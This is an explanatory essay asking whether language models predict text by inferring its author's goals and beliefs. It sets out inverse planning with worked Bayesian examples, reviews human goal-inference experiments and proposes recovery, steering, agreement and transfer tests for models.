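# Do language models predict text by inferring the author's goals and beliefs?

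## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. The right estimate often depends on who is writing and why. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A sincere believer might continue with the way the plants respond to touch. A comedy writer might continue with the noise a rutabaga makes under the grater, and a philosophy teacher who needs a silly premise for an exercise might make up a study. The grammar and topic are the same each time, but the writers have different beliefs and want different things from the reader, so a program that predicts the continuation well has to be sensitive to those differences in some way.

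How language models predict text is an open question. Cognitive scientists model how people infer each other's thoughts as inverse planning, in which an observer assumes that a person acts sensibly on their goals and beliefs, and works back from the action to those goals and beliefs. Since writing is an action, a language model might predict text by working back from the words to the author's goals and beliefs. It might instead reach the same predictions by a method that takes less computation.

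### Prediction and training

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The program uses the final layer's state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. In symbols, the model is a distribution p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token and the rest is the text so far. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

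Developers first train a language model on books, news articles, code and forum conversations, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. They don't tell the model what an author believed or wanted. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses the standard term "base model" for a model with only this training. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers have it imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and later reward the kinds of answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

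A base model is trained only to predict text that people wrote, which makes it the cleaner case for a question about authors. Post-training may alter what a model represents about an author, or how it uses what it represents, so a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other. Laubrock prompted six base models and their post-trained versions to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Given the same prompt, the post-trained version separated the two kinds of text less well than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons.

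Working back from text to author is a matter of probabilities, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in five people who write the rutabaga sentence believe it and the rest are joking, and that 30% of the believers but only 5% of the jokers go on to cite a laboratory study. The text cites one. The probability that its author is a believer is now

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6.

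This 0.6 is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. It changes the forecast for the rest of the text. If half of all believers and a tenth of all jokers end by demanding a change in the law, regardless of what they wrote earlier, the chance of such a demand rises from 18% to 34%. But a program can output 34% without computing the 0.6, because it might have learned from many texts how often demands of this kind follow citations of this kind.

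### Author, narrator, character, Assistant

The author of a text is whoever produced it, and is easily confused with others who have their own goals and beliefs, such as a narrator. Charlotte Perkins Gilman's novel *Herland* (1915) opens with its narrator complaining that he has lost his notes and pictures and must write from memory. He wants readers to believe in the country he visited, while Gilman, the author, knew it didn't exist and wanted readers to reconsider their own. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the passage as an example in prompts that ask a model to classify narrators, in this case by whether the narrative shows verbal tics. A correct answer is about the narrator and need not mention Gilman.

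A story's characters have goals and beliefs distinct from its author's. Marks and colleagues print a short story, partly written by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that continuing such a story requires modeling the beliefs and desires of Linda and David "and of the story's implicit author". David's ambition explains why the reference is lukewarm, but not why the story is about a reference or whether he will be found out at the end. On this point, *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) draws on the narrative theorist James Phelan, who holds that an author's intentions show in how the author selects and arranges the story's events.

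Many of the experiments cited on this subject test inferences about characters rather than authors. The classic example is the false-belief task. In a version that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a protagonist finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what the protagonist thinks is inside. *PICTURE* (2026) draws 3,340 questions from three popular benchmarks, BigToM, ToMi and FANToM, to measure how well models reason about characters' false beliefs. The stories in ToMi come from templates, so they hardly have an author whose mind a model could infer. Good scores on such questions are evidence about author inference only if we assume that a model uses the same machinery for the person behind the text as for the people in it. Andreas makes a claim about both the agent that produced a context and "other agents mentioned within it", and it is easy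 to mistake evidence for one part of that claim for evidence for the other.

A chat model receives a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it generates the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as something like a character, distinct from both the program that generates the words and the product that customers use. It is one of many personas, which are sets of traits, beliefs and goals that a model can write as. Unlike text that someone else has already written, the Assistant's turns have no earlier author whose goals the model could get right or wrong. Whatever the model has learned about the Assistant, in training and from the conversation so far, helps determine what the Assistant says next.

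### Three routes to the same prediction

The simplest way to arrive at the 34% is surface continuation, in which the model maps the words so far to the words that tend to follow, without representing the author. The crudest version counts short sequences of words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) notes that a predictor that uses only the last few words loses the information that a scene takes place in a bar, and may continue an order with a three-course menu. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that language models also fit the statistics of short token sequences early in training, and more complex structure later. Because a finished model can use far more than the last few words, the stronger version of surface continuation allows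 patterns of any length, as long as the prediction does not pass through a summary of the person writing. It can still use summaries of other things, such as the hidden fact that the scene is a bar, which improves prediction but does not describe anyone's mind.

Direct recognition adds a variable for the author's traits. The model has learned to map features of a text to these traits, which then shape its predictions. Similarly, a listener can tell within a few words that a speaker is from Glasgow, and form expectations about the next few, without a theory of why anyone would talk that way. A model of this kind might classify the rutabaga author as a crank and predict more of what cranks write, but it would not represent what the crank is trying to achieve.

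Inverse planning needs a forward model, which maps an agent's goals, beliefs and costs to the actions or words the agent is likely to choose. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes the human version, in which a forward planning model simulates how approximately rational agents perceive, plan and act, and Bayes' rule is then used to infer from behavior the mental contents that probably caused it. Applied to text, the forward model predicts what someone would write if they thought rutabagas feel pain and wanted readers to stop eating them, including what that person would take care to leave out. The backward step compares many such candidate authors with the words on the page.

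These accounts can both be true, at least in people. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models human observers as using quick cues to propose a handful of goals, then inverse planning to discard those that would make the observed actions irrational. This model predicted people's guesses better than either cue-based guessing alone or exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of goals. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 people watching animated shapes help or hinder each other. In the same two brain regions, a recognition model and an inverse planning model each explained part of the activity that the other did not. A language model could also combine the two processes, and we would then need to find out how much each contributes to its predictions.

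### Four tests

Accurate prediction cannot decide between the accounts, since any of them could produce it. Four further tests do better.

Recovery means that an observer can infer the author's traits and goals from the model. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal states. If the probe works on texts it wasn't trained on, those states contain information about the property.

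Probing can show that a model contains information about the author, but Barez and colleagues list "the model uses" a property among the claims that probing cannot support. A model that only does surface continuation can also pass the recovery test, because words carry traces of whoever wrote them, and any network that keeps track of words will therefore contain information about authors. Laubrock's probes distinguished human from AI chat messages with a median sensitivity of 1.35, where 0 is chance, but a plain classifier on word frequencies, with no language model, reached 1.73. Passing the test is therefore compatible with all three accounts, though failing it would be strong evidence against both direct recognition and inverse planning.

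Dependence means that the model's representation of the author's traits and goals affects its output. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's internal states as it runs and observing how the output changes. If adding a vector for "the author is joking" makes the continuation funnier, that direction in the model's states has some causal influence on what it writes.

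The second test is separate from the first because a model can hold information that doesn't affect its output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a property may be readable from a model's states without governing its choices, and treats readout and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. The states of Laubrock's models, for example, separated human from AI texts, but when asked outright, many of the models answered near chance and some leaned the wrong way. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on newspaper articles, which means that its preference for "AI" tended to be stronger for human articles than for AI ones. Answering a question about a text is a different task from continuing it, though, so the same information might still shape the continuation. A simpler form of the dependence test changes a cue in the prompt, such as the writer's stated profession.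 This form is also weaker, since new words in the prompt would change the output under surface continuation too. Barez and colleagues warn that one steering vector may disturb several features at once, so successful steering is evidence of influence but doesn't establish the mechanism.

Another test is whether the model's predictions of actions agree with its inferences about mental states. An inverse planner uses one forward model for both, so the mental states it infers from an action should be the ones its own action predictions imply. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, call this prediction-inference agreement, and testing it doesn't require the model to think like a human. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predict what a character would do under every combination of beliefs, desires and circumstances in a small made-up world.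 They inverted those predictions with Bayes' rule and compared the result with GPT-4o's answers when asked directly for the character's beliefs and desires. The two matched poorly. Direct recognition gives no reason to expect a match, because it can learn the mapping from minds to actions and the mapping from actions to minds separately. But a mismatch is weaker evidence against inverse planning than it seems, because if answers can fail to use what a model represents, as Laubrock found, some of the disagreement may arise in the answering.

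The agreement test also checks more than whether answers are right. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves false-belief tasks, and found components that track divergence between a representation and the current state of the world. An out-of-date photograph can diverge from the world in this way, just as a mistaken person's belief can. A correct answer about a mind therefore need not come from a model of minds, although the results don't rule out additional computations specific to belief.

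One question is whether an inference depends on how much effort an action took and what else the agent could have done. Another is whether it carries over to new goals. Muchovej and colleagues built a world in which a character stands next to a box of fruit, with a basket about fifty steps away. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes, so the walk reveals both a belief and a dislike. If the basket were at his feet, the same choice would reveal much less. Effort and alternatives matter in writing too. David could have written warm praise as quickly as faint praise, so the absence of warm praise from the reference is informative. People appear to weigh such things together. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the model that best captured their judgments combined the value of a goal, physical effort and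 the downsides particular to a relationship in a single account of how agents choose actions.

The transfer half has already separated recognition from inverse planning as models of human judgment. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, compared the two on animations of interacting shapes that people had rated as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Recognition matched the ratings better on familiar kinds of scene. Inverse planning matched them better on 100 videos with new layouts and new goals, but it required thousands of times as much computation. Recognition's accuracy on the new videos still approached the level at which people agree with each other.

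| Test | Surface continuation | Direct recognition | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Can pass, since words carry traces of their author | Passes | Passes |
| Dependence, tested by steering | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Agreement | No reason to pass | No reason to pass, though training on both directions may produce a match | Passes |
| Costs and transfer | Fails outside familiar patterns | Passes in familiar cases, weakens in new ones | Passes |

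The last row is the hardest to apply to a language model. Malik and Isik knew exactly which goals and layouts were absent from their recognition model's training data. Experimenters seldom know this about a model trained on a large share of the world's published text, and a goal that seems new to them may be one that thousands of authors have already written about.

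## How people infer goals from actions

Most tests of inverse planning in people use a figure moving across a simple map. The experimenter chooses the possible goals and the length of every route, and so knows exactly how much effort each action took and what else the figure could have done. This is rarely possible with a text. Participants watch the figure and say what they think its goal is, and the experimenter compares their answers with those of a mathematical model.

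### The model, step by step

A planner assigns each available action a utility, which is the reward it brings minus what it costs:

U(a, g) = R(a, g) − C(a)

Here a is an action and g is the agent's goal. A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest utility. People sometimes don't, so the model uses a softmax rule, which makes better actions likelier without making them certain:

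P(a | g) = exp(β U(a, g)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, g))

The sum runs over every action a′ that the agent could have taken. The parameter β controls how closely behavior follows utility. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into a posterior over goals:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

Suppose a near shop sells only coffee, and a far shop sells coffee and tea. Walking to the near shop lowers a customer's utility by 1, and walking to the far one lowers it by 3. Her preferred drink adds 5, and the other drink adds nothing. Before she sets off, she is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. β is 1.

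| She wants | Utility of near shop | Utility of far shop | Chance of walking to far shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.119 |
| Tea | 0 − 1 = −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.953 |

She walks to the far shop. The probability that she wants tea is now 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119) = 0.89.

Now suppose the far shop moves next door to the other, so that reaching either takes 1 unit of effort. A coffee drinker has no reason to prefer either, and chooses the shop with tea half the time. A tea drinker chooses it with probability 0.993. The probability that a customer who chooses it wants tea is now only 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.500) = 0.67. The choice reveals less because it no longer takes extra effort. Researchers can test for goal inference in a language model by checking whether its estimate depends on effort in this way. An observer who had merely learned that people in tea shops tend to want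 tea would give the same answer in both cases.

The answer also depends on how reliably the observer thinks she plans. In the original layout, the probability of tea after she walks to the far shop is only 0.62 if β is 0.2 instead of 1, and above 0.99 if β is 3.

The observer predicts her next action by averaging the predictions under each of her possible goals, weighted by the goal's posterior probability. Before the first walk, the chance that she would go to the far shop was 0.54. After it, the chance that she will go there tomorrow is 0.86, if her tastes stay the same. A language model that predicted text by inverse planning would also need to average over the author's possible goals to predict the next words.

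People act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. If the agent can't see everything, the observer has to work out what someone with each combination of goal and belief would do. Suppose one in five customers thinks the near shop is closed, regardless of what they like to drink. A coffee drinker who thinks this behaves just like a tea drinker. The probability that a customer who walks to the far shop wants tea is now 0.77 instead of 0.89, and the probability that she thinks the near shop is closed rises from 0.20 to 0.31. If the observer then learns that she wanted coffee, the probability that she has this belief rises to 0.67, because a mistaken belief is now the best explanation for the long walk.

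### Mazes and food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared models of this kind with people's judgments in three experiments. In the first, 16 participants watched a dot move through a room with three marked goals and, at various points, rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the dot's way, and in some versions it had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants lowered their estimate for the goal that the gap led to. They didn't do so when the dot took the same path around a solid wall, so their estimates depended on a route that the dot hadn't taken.

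In the second experiment, participants saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched several trips and predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. The researchers fitted three inverse planners, which differed in the goals they allowed, and a heuristic that took the dot's goal to be whatever it had most recently moved toward. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers on trials held out from the fitting, where 1 is a perfect match.

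| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic scored within 0.01 of the best inverse planner and beat the other two. Most of the paths headed fairly directly for one goal, and the models agree on such paths, so the close scores are unsurprising. The models disagreed on trials where the last few moves suited goals A and B equally well but the dot had earlier gone past a gap leading to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B on these trials, while the heuristic rated them about the same. A high average score on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a person or a language model is doing inverse planning. Cases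 where a simpler rule gives a different answer provide stronger evidence.

The third experiment tested whether people used the goals they inferred to predict the dot's movements. When the dot repeatedly detoured through one spot, people expected it to do the same from other starting points. Bigger detours strengthened this expectation, as the model predicts, because a dot heading only for the final goal would be unlikely to take so many extra steps.

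No single inverse planner performed best in all three experiments, though, and the best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results support the general idea that people infer goals by assuming that others act efficiently more than they support any one account of which goals people consider. Participants also knew that the dots stood for intelligent aliens, so they didn't have to decide whether the dots had goals.

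*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the study of goal inference to beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it and around a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. There is no Mexican truck in the scene, so this goal can't be inferred by choosing among the things he walked toward.

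The full model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and plans by softmax, with a small penalty for each step. Across 73 scenarios, its answers correlated with those of 16 participants at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are reached 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version without the penalty for walking did about as badly, with 0.75 and 0.10. The penalty matters even for inferring beliefs because a student who didn't mind walking might go around the building without expecting anything in particular to be there.

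A fourth model had no representation of a mind. It combined cues from the student's movements, using ten weights fitted to people's ratings. It predicted judgments of belief about as well as the full model (0.77), but was the worst of the four on desires (0.62). Its predictions of belief mostly fell into two clusters, so it captured the broad pattern of people's judgments but missed the finer differences. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where each food cart stood from the path of a customer who could see the carts. The cue-based model did worse there, scoring 0.61 with 48 fitted weights, against 0.91 for the full model.

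The full model also had limits. The researchers left out five scenarios that no rational agent would produce. Within a given type of scenario, the model's predictions about desires were almost uncorrelated with people's answers (a partial correlation of 0.07), although it predicted only small differences there. People may respond to large differences in cost and ignore small ones.

### Costs, mistakes and relationships

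Young children consider how hard an action is when they interpret other people's choices. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, argue that people assume from an early age that others choose whatever gives them the most reward for the least cost. In one of their experiments, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds said it preferred crackers, though it had picked each snack once. In another experiment, two puppets both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers, because only that puppet had a reason to climb.

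People use the same reasoning to infer what an agent knows. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose an unfamiliar fruit, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children judged that this puppet had never tried the fruit. It had chosen the fruit because it wrongly expected to like it.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people think others act, and that real behavior often differs from it. An observer can infer goals by inverting a forward model that is inaccurate. For the same reason, a language model could pass the agreement test even if its predictions of behavior were wrong.

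*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges that softmax can account for unsystematic deviations from the best action but not for other kinds of irrationality. People who don't think far enough ahead, for example, make systematic mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem in a maze of locked doors. The agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then gets stuck because it should have collected two other keys first. No sensible plan for getting the gem includes that move, but an observer can still tell that the agent wanted the gem.

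In their model, an agent searches through a limited number of future states, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, drops those that predicted poorly, and tries out replacements. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, and so never has to solve the whole maze for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this method inferred the right goals even from failed attempts, often with orders of magnitude less computation than a standard method. An author can fail in a similar way, by conceding in the second paragraph a point that the conclusion depends on. A reader who assumes that authors plan only a limited way ahead could still infer what the essay was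 meant to prove.

In all these studies the researchers had to specify the agent's options by hand. A September 2026 study, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, used a language model for this instead. Its 1,554 participants read stories such as one about two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito. They could have fetched a knife and divided it, or left without eating. The cost of each option is the effort it takes plus the discomfort it causes, where

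discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ determines how quickly it reduces the discomfort. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, usually listed two to four alternatives and scored every option for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the goal. A separate program applied the softmax and Bayes' rule.

Participants' inferences followed the same logic as the shop example. When two people bit from the same burrito, participants took this as stronger evidence that they badly wanted it if they were on formal terms, since they had more discomfort to overcome. They took it as weaker evidence that the two were close if a knife was hard to get. The full model's correlation with average judgments was about 0.99 for the food stories, almost as high as the variation between participants allowed. A model without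 discomfort did not capture the effects of the relationship, and a model with only discomfort did not capture the effects of desire and effort. Weights fitted only to the food stories also predicted judgments about shared towels, beds and secrets, with a correlation of 0.98. The reported fits include an adjustment to how much weight each alternative gets, which the researchers added after seeing where their preregistered version fell short.

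Participants in the study read about actions instead of watching them, which brings inverse planning close to the case of text. But the language model didn't perform the inference. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly, with a language model writing the description of the agent and an inverse planner drawing the conclusions. These results suggest that language models have much of the knowledge that a forward model needs, such as what people might do in a situation and how much effort it would take. They don't show whether language models use that knowledge to infer goals from actions.

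### Do people use cheaper strategies?

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to plan for every agent that might have produced the action. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often don't need to do this. When someone steps into a crosswalk, a driver can rely on the usual script for crosswalks without asking where the pedestrian is going or why. The paper's method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that would reproduce an agent's behavior so far. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and uses the most likely ones to predict the next action. In a grid world and a simulated household, ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than other methods, one of which combined a language model with inverse planning. It also predicted human players' moves as accurately as people did. Ten hand-written scripts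 generated much of the behavior in the grid world, which favored ROTE, but this doesn't affect the results for human players.

A script and a goal can make the same predictions for a long time. "She always goes to the far shop" predicts tomorrow's walk as well as "she wants tea" does. But if the near shop starts selling tea, the script still predicts the far shop, while the preference for tea predicts the near one with probability 0.88. Because simple strategies such as scripts are a serious rival to goal inference in familiar situations, the transfer test uses new ones.

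Defenders of inverse planning reply that people can reduce the computation it takes. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, the demanding reasoning covers only the few alternatives that come to mind, and in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* quick cues narrow down the goals before any planning starts. People may also reason about others only when the benefit justifies the effort. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had participants hunt for treasure in a game where they could pay to search for themselves or pay less to watch an expert player take a step. A model that inferred the expert's goal and weighed what watching would reveal against the fee predicted how long people watched (r = 0.83). On one map people watched for 2.9 steps on average, and for 7.0 when two more characters might have held the object they needed.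 But the game charged for watching and not for thinking, so the study shows that people are selective about gathering evidence and is only weak evidence that they are selective about reasoning.

The other reply is that inverse planning describes what people compute and leaves open how they compute it, which is how the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues presents it. They suggest that a neural network could learn to approximate the same answers quickly. This protects the theory from the objection that inverse planning takes too much computation, but it also weakens what the experiments can show. If a learned shortcut would fit the data equally well, a good fit doesn't establish that people, or language models, are running a planner in reverse.

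### Can behavior alone reveal goals?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone doesn't determine what a person wants. The paper models a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p turns R into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because p could ignore R and always output the behavior that was observed.

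Suppose our customer goes to the far shop every day. She may want tea and plan well, she may hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or she may want nothing and walk there out of fixed habit. All three explanations fit what she does. If they also imply the same behavior in every possible situation, we can't tell them apart by observing her further.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of reward and planner. Any pair that fits the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it. The habit account contains almost nothing else, so it is among the shortest. The perverse account reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner in the sensible account, which adds very little to the program. They call these results semi-formal because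 the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest.

People still infer goals from actions, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they could not have derived from behavior alone. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose one such assumption, that by default actions are burdensome and outcomes are rewarding. People consider other explanations, such as that someone is walking for pleasure, only when this assumption fails to explain the action. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore compatible with people using inverse planning, and it explains why an inverse planner needs built-in assumptions about how agents plan.

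This ambiguity matters more for a system trained only to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the right explanation for that behavior would not improve the observer's predictions. Training a language model to predict text therefore does not directly favor the tea lover explanation over the perverse tea hater one, provided that both lead to the same words. The model might still learn the ordinary human assumptions, because people often write about what others want and where they went wrong.

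### Authors plan for their readers

Unlike the customer in the example, who walks to a shop to get a drink and doesn't care what an onlooker infers, authors write to be read. *Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra et al., 2024) models a storyteller as someone who expects the audience to infer goals and beliefs from what happens in the story, and who chooses events to produce those inferences. In this model, a plot twist is a sequence of actions that leads the audience to one conclusion and then overturns it. The rational speech acts model applies a similar idea to how a speaker chooses a phrase.

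Suppose that half of all coffee drinkers want to pass for tea drinkers and always walk to the far shop when someone is watching. An onlooker who sees a customer walk there and doesn't know about the pretense still assigns a probability of 0.89 to her wanting tea. An onlooker who knows about it assigns only 0.63. Acting for an audience can also make inference easier, as when a real tea drinker takes an obvious detour to show that she wants tea. The onlooker therefore has to infer both what the customer wants and what she wants others to think.

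An author's goals are also harder to infer than a walker's because a reader sees less than someone watching the walker. The observer can see how far away a shop is, but the reader can't see how long a sentence took to write or which versions the author deleted. The author could also have written almost anything, which is a much wider choice than a walker's few routes.

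## Why predicting text might require inferring its author

What comes next in a text depends on its author, so training a base model to predict text may lead it to infer who wrote the text and why, even though developers don't give it this information.

### The best prediction is an average over authors

Suppose each text in a corpus has one author, a, where "author" covers everything about the writer that affects the words, including goals and beliefs. Let x be the text so far and w the next token. The rules of probability then give

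p(w | x) = Σ p(a | x) p(w | a, x)

The sum runs over every possible author. The term p(a | x) is the posterior probability of an author given the text so far, and p(w | a, x) is the chance that this author would write w next. The same kind of average produced the 34% in the rutabaga example: 0.6 × 0.5 for the believers plus 0.4 × 0.1 for the jokers. When the next token arrives, Bayes' rule updates the posterior:

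p(a | x, w) = p(a | x) p(w | a, x) / p(w | x)

The term p(w | a, x) appears in both formulas, so a program that computed both would pass the agreement test automatically.

Training penalizes a model by −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, restate a standard proof that the predictor with the lowest average penalty is this kind of weighted average. In the rutabaga example, a program that ignored the laboratory study and predicted 18% would be penalized about 0.1 bits more per text, on average, than one that predicted 34%. Training adds up these small differences over trillions of tokens.

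Inferring the author helps only if something about the author stays the same across passages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that the author's behavior can still vary with the situation. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, as long as persona and situation together predict what they do.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to conversation, with the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals as the hidden variable. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogues. A model that has learned how people talk should give human replies about the same probability as its own. The base models came close to this, while the post-trained models gave their own replies very high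 probability and human replies much less. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model one fixed personality that no longer adapts to the conversation. Their results suggest that the mixture formula describes base models better than post-trained ones, but a model could match people's overall predictability without estimating who is speaking.

### From beliefs and desires to words

Andreas gives a more detailed account of the author, in three steps:

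(B, D) ~ p_agent
I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)
U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The first step picks an author from the population, with beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. The author then forms an intention I to communicate something that will lead readers to act as the author wishes, and expresses this intention as an utterance U. Developers collect only the utterances. A language model is therefore a smoothed version of p(U), which averages over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that could have produced each text.

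Andreas makes two claims about models trained this way. C1 is that, while predicting words, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. C2 is that these representations affect the prediction the way an author's state of mind affects what they write. The recovery test is relevant to C1 and the dependence test to C2. Andreas illustrates both claims with a small network trained on an invented encyclopedia whose contributors disagree about the facts.

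Inverse planning is a stronger claim than C1 and C2 together. In Andreas's model, planning happens inside p_intention, where the author works out what to say to get what they want. A language model could skip this step by learning which wordings usually go with which intentions. C1 and C2 would then be true, but the model would be using direct recognition.

Andreas expects models to discover intentions, as they discover grammar, because both are hidden structure that makes text easier to predict. But attempts to learn grammar from raw text have often found the wrong structure, and Andreas warns that the same may happen with intentions. In one example from 2022, a version of GPT-3 received a sentence whose writer never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and added that she always made it for them. Both statements are grammatical, but no author with coherent beliefs would make them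 together. Andreas also acknowledges that some text in real corpora comes from automated processes with no intention behind it.

### Authors, characters and whole scenes

Other theories use the same formula with a different hidden variable. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the hidden variable is a concept that shapes a whole document. The paper aims to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 favors "Polish". On the paper's account, the model infers from the examples that the concept is the one behind short biographies, which usually give a nationality after a name.

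Each example makes the right concept more probable relative to the wrong ones. If each example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples make the wrong concept 1,024 times less probable relative to the right one. But real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the prompt is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if each example provides more information about the concept than the odd format removes. They also trained small networks on artificial documents and found that in-context learning depended on those documents having hidden concepts.

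The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. The concepts in the proof are patterns of transition between hidden states, with no beliefs or goals. It therefore explains how training on prediction can lead a model to infer a hidden variable, but gives no reason to think that this variable is a person. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea to personas. It proposes that examples in a prompt change a persona's weight according to how likely that persona would be to produce them, while activation steering changes the persona's prior probability.

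Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss the character a chat model plays. They build on the pseudonymous writer janus, who described a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters, or simulacra. The simulator has no goals of its own, though its characters may appear to. Shanahan and colleagues compare the simulator to an improviser who has not settled on a role. In their example, a chat model plays 20 questions and has to think of an object without naming it. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well, so no object was fixed at the start.

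A program could generate text from the mixture formula in more than one way. It could pick an author at random and write the whole text as that author, or it could average over all authors again at every token. Both methods produce each possible text with the same probability, so a finished text that reads like the work of one person doesn't show that the program chose an author before it began. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so their theory is compatible with surface continuation, direct recognition and inverse planning.

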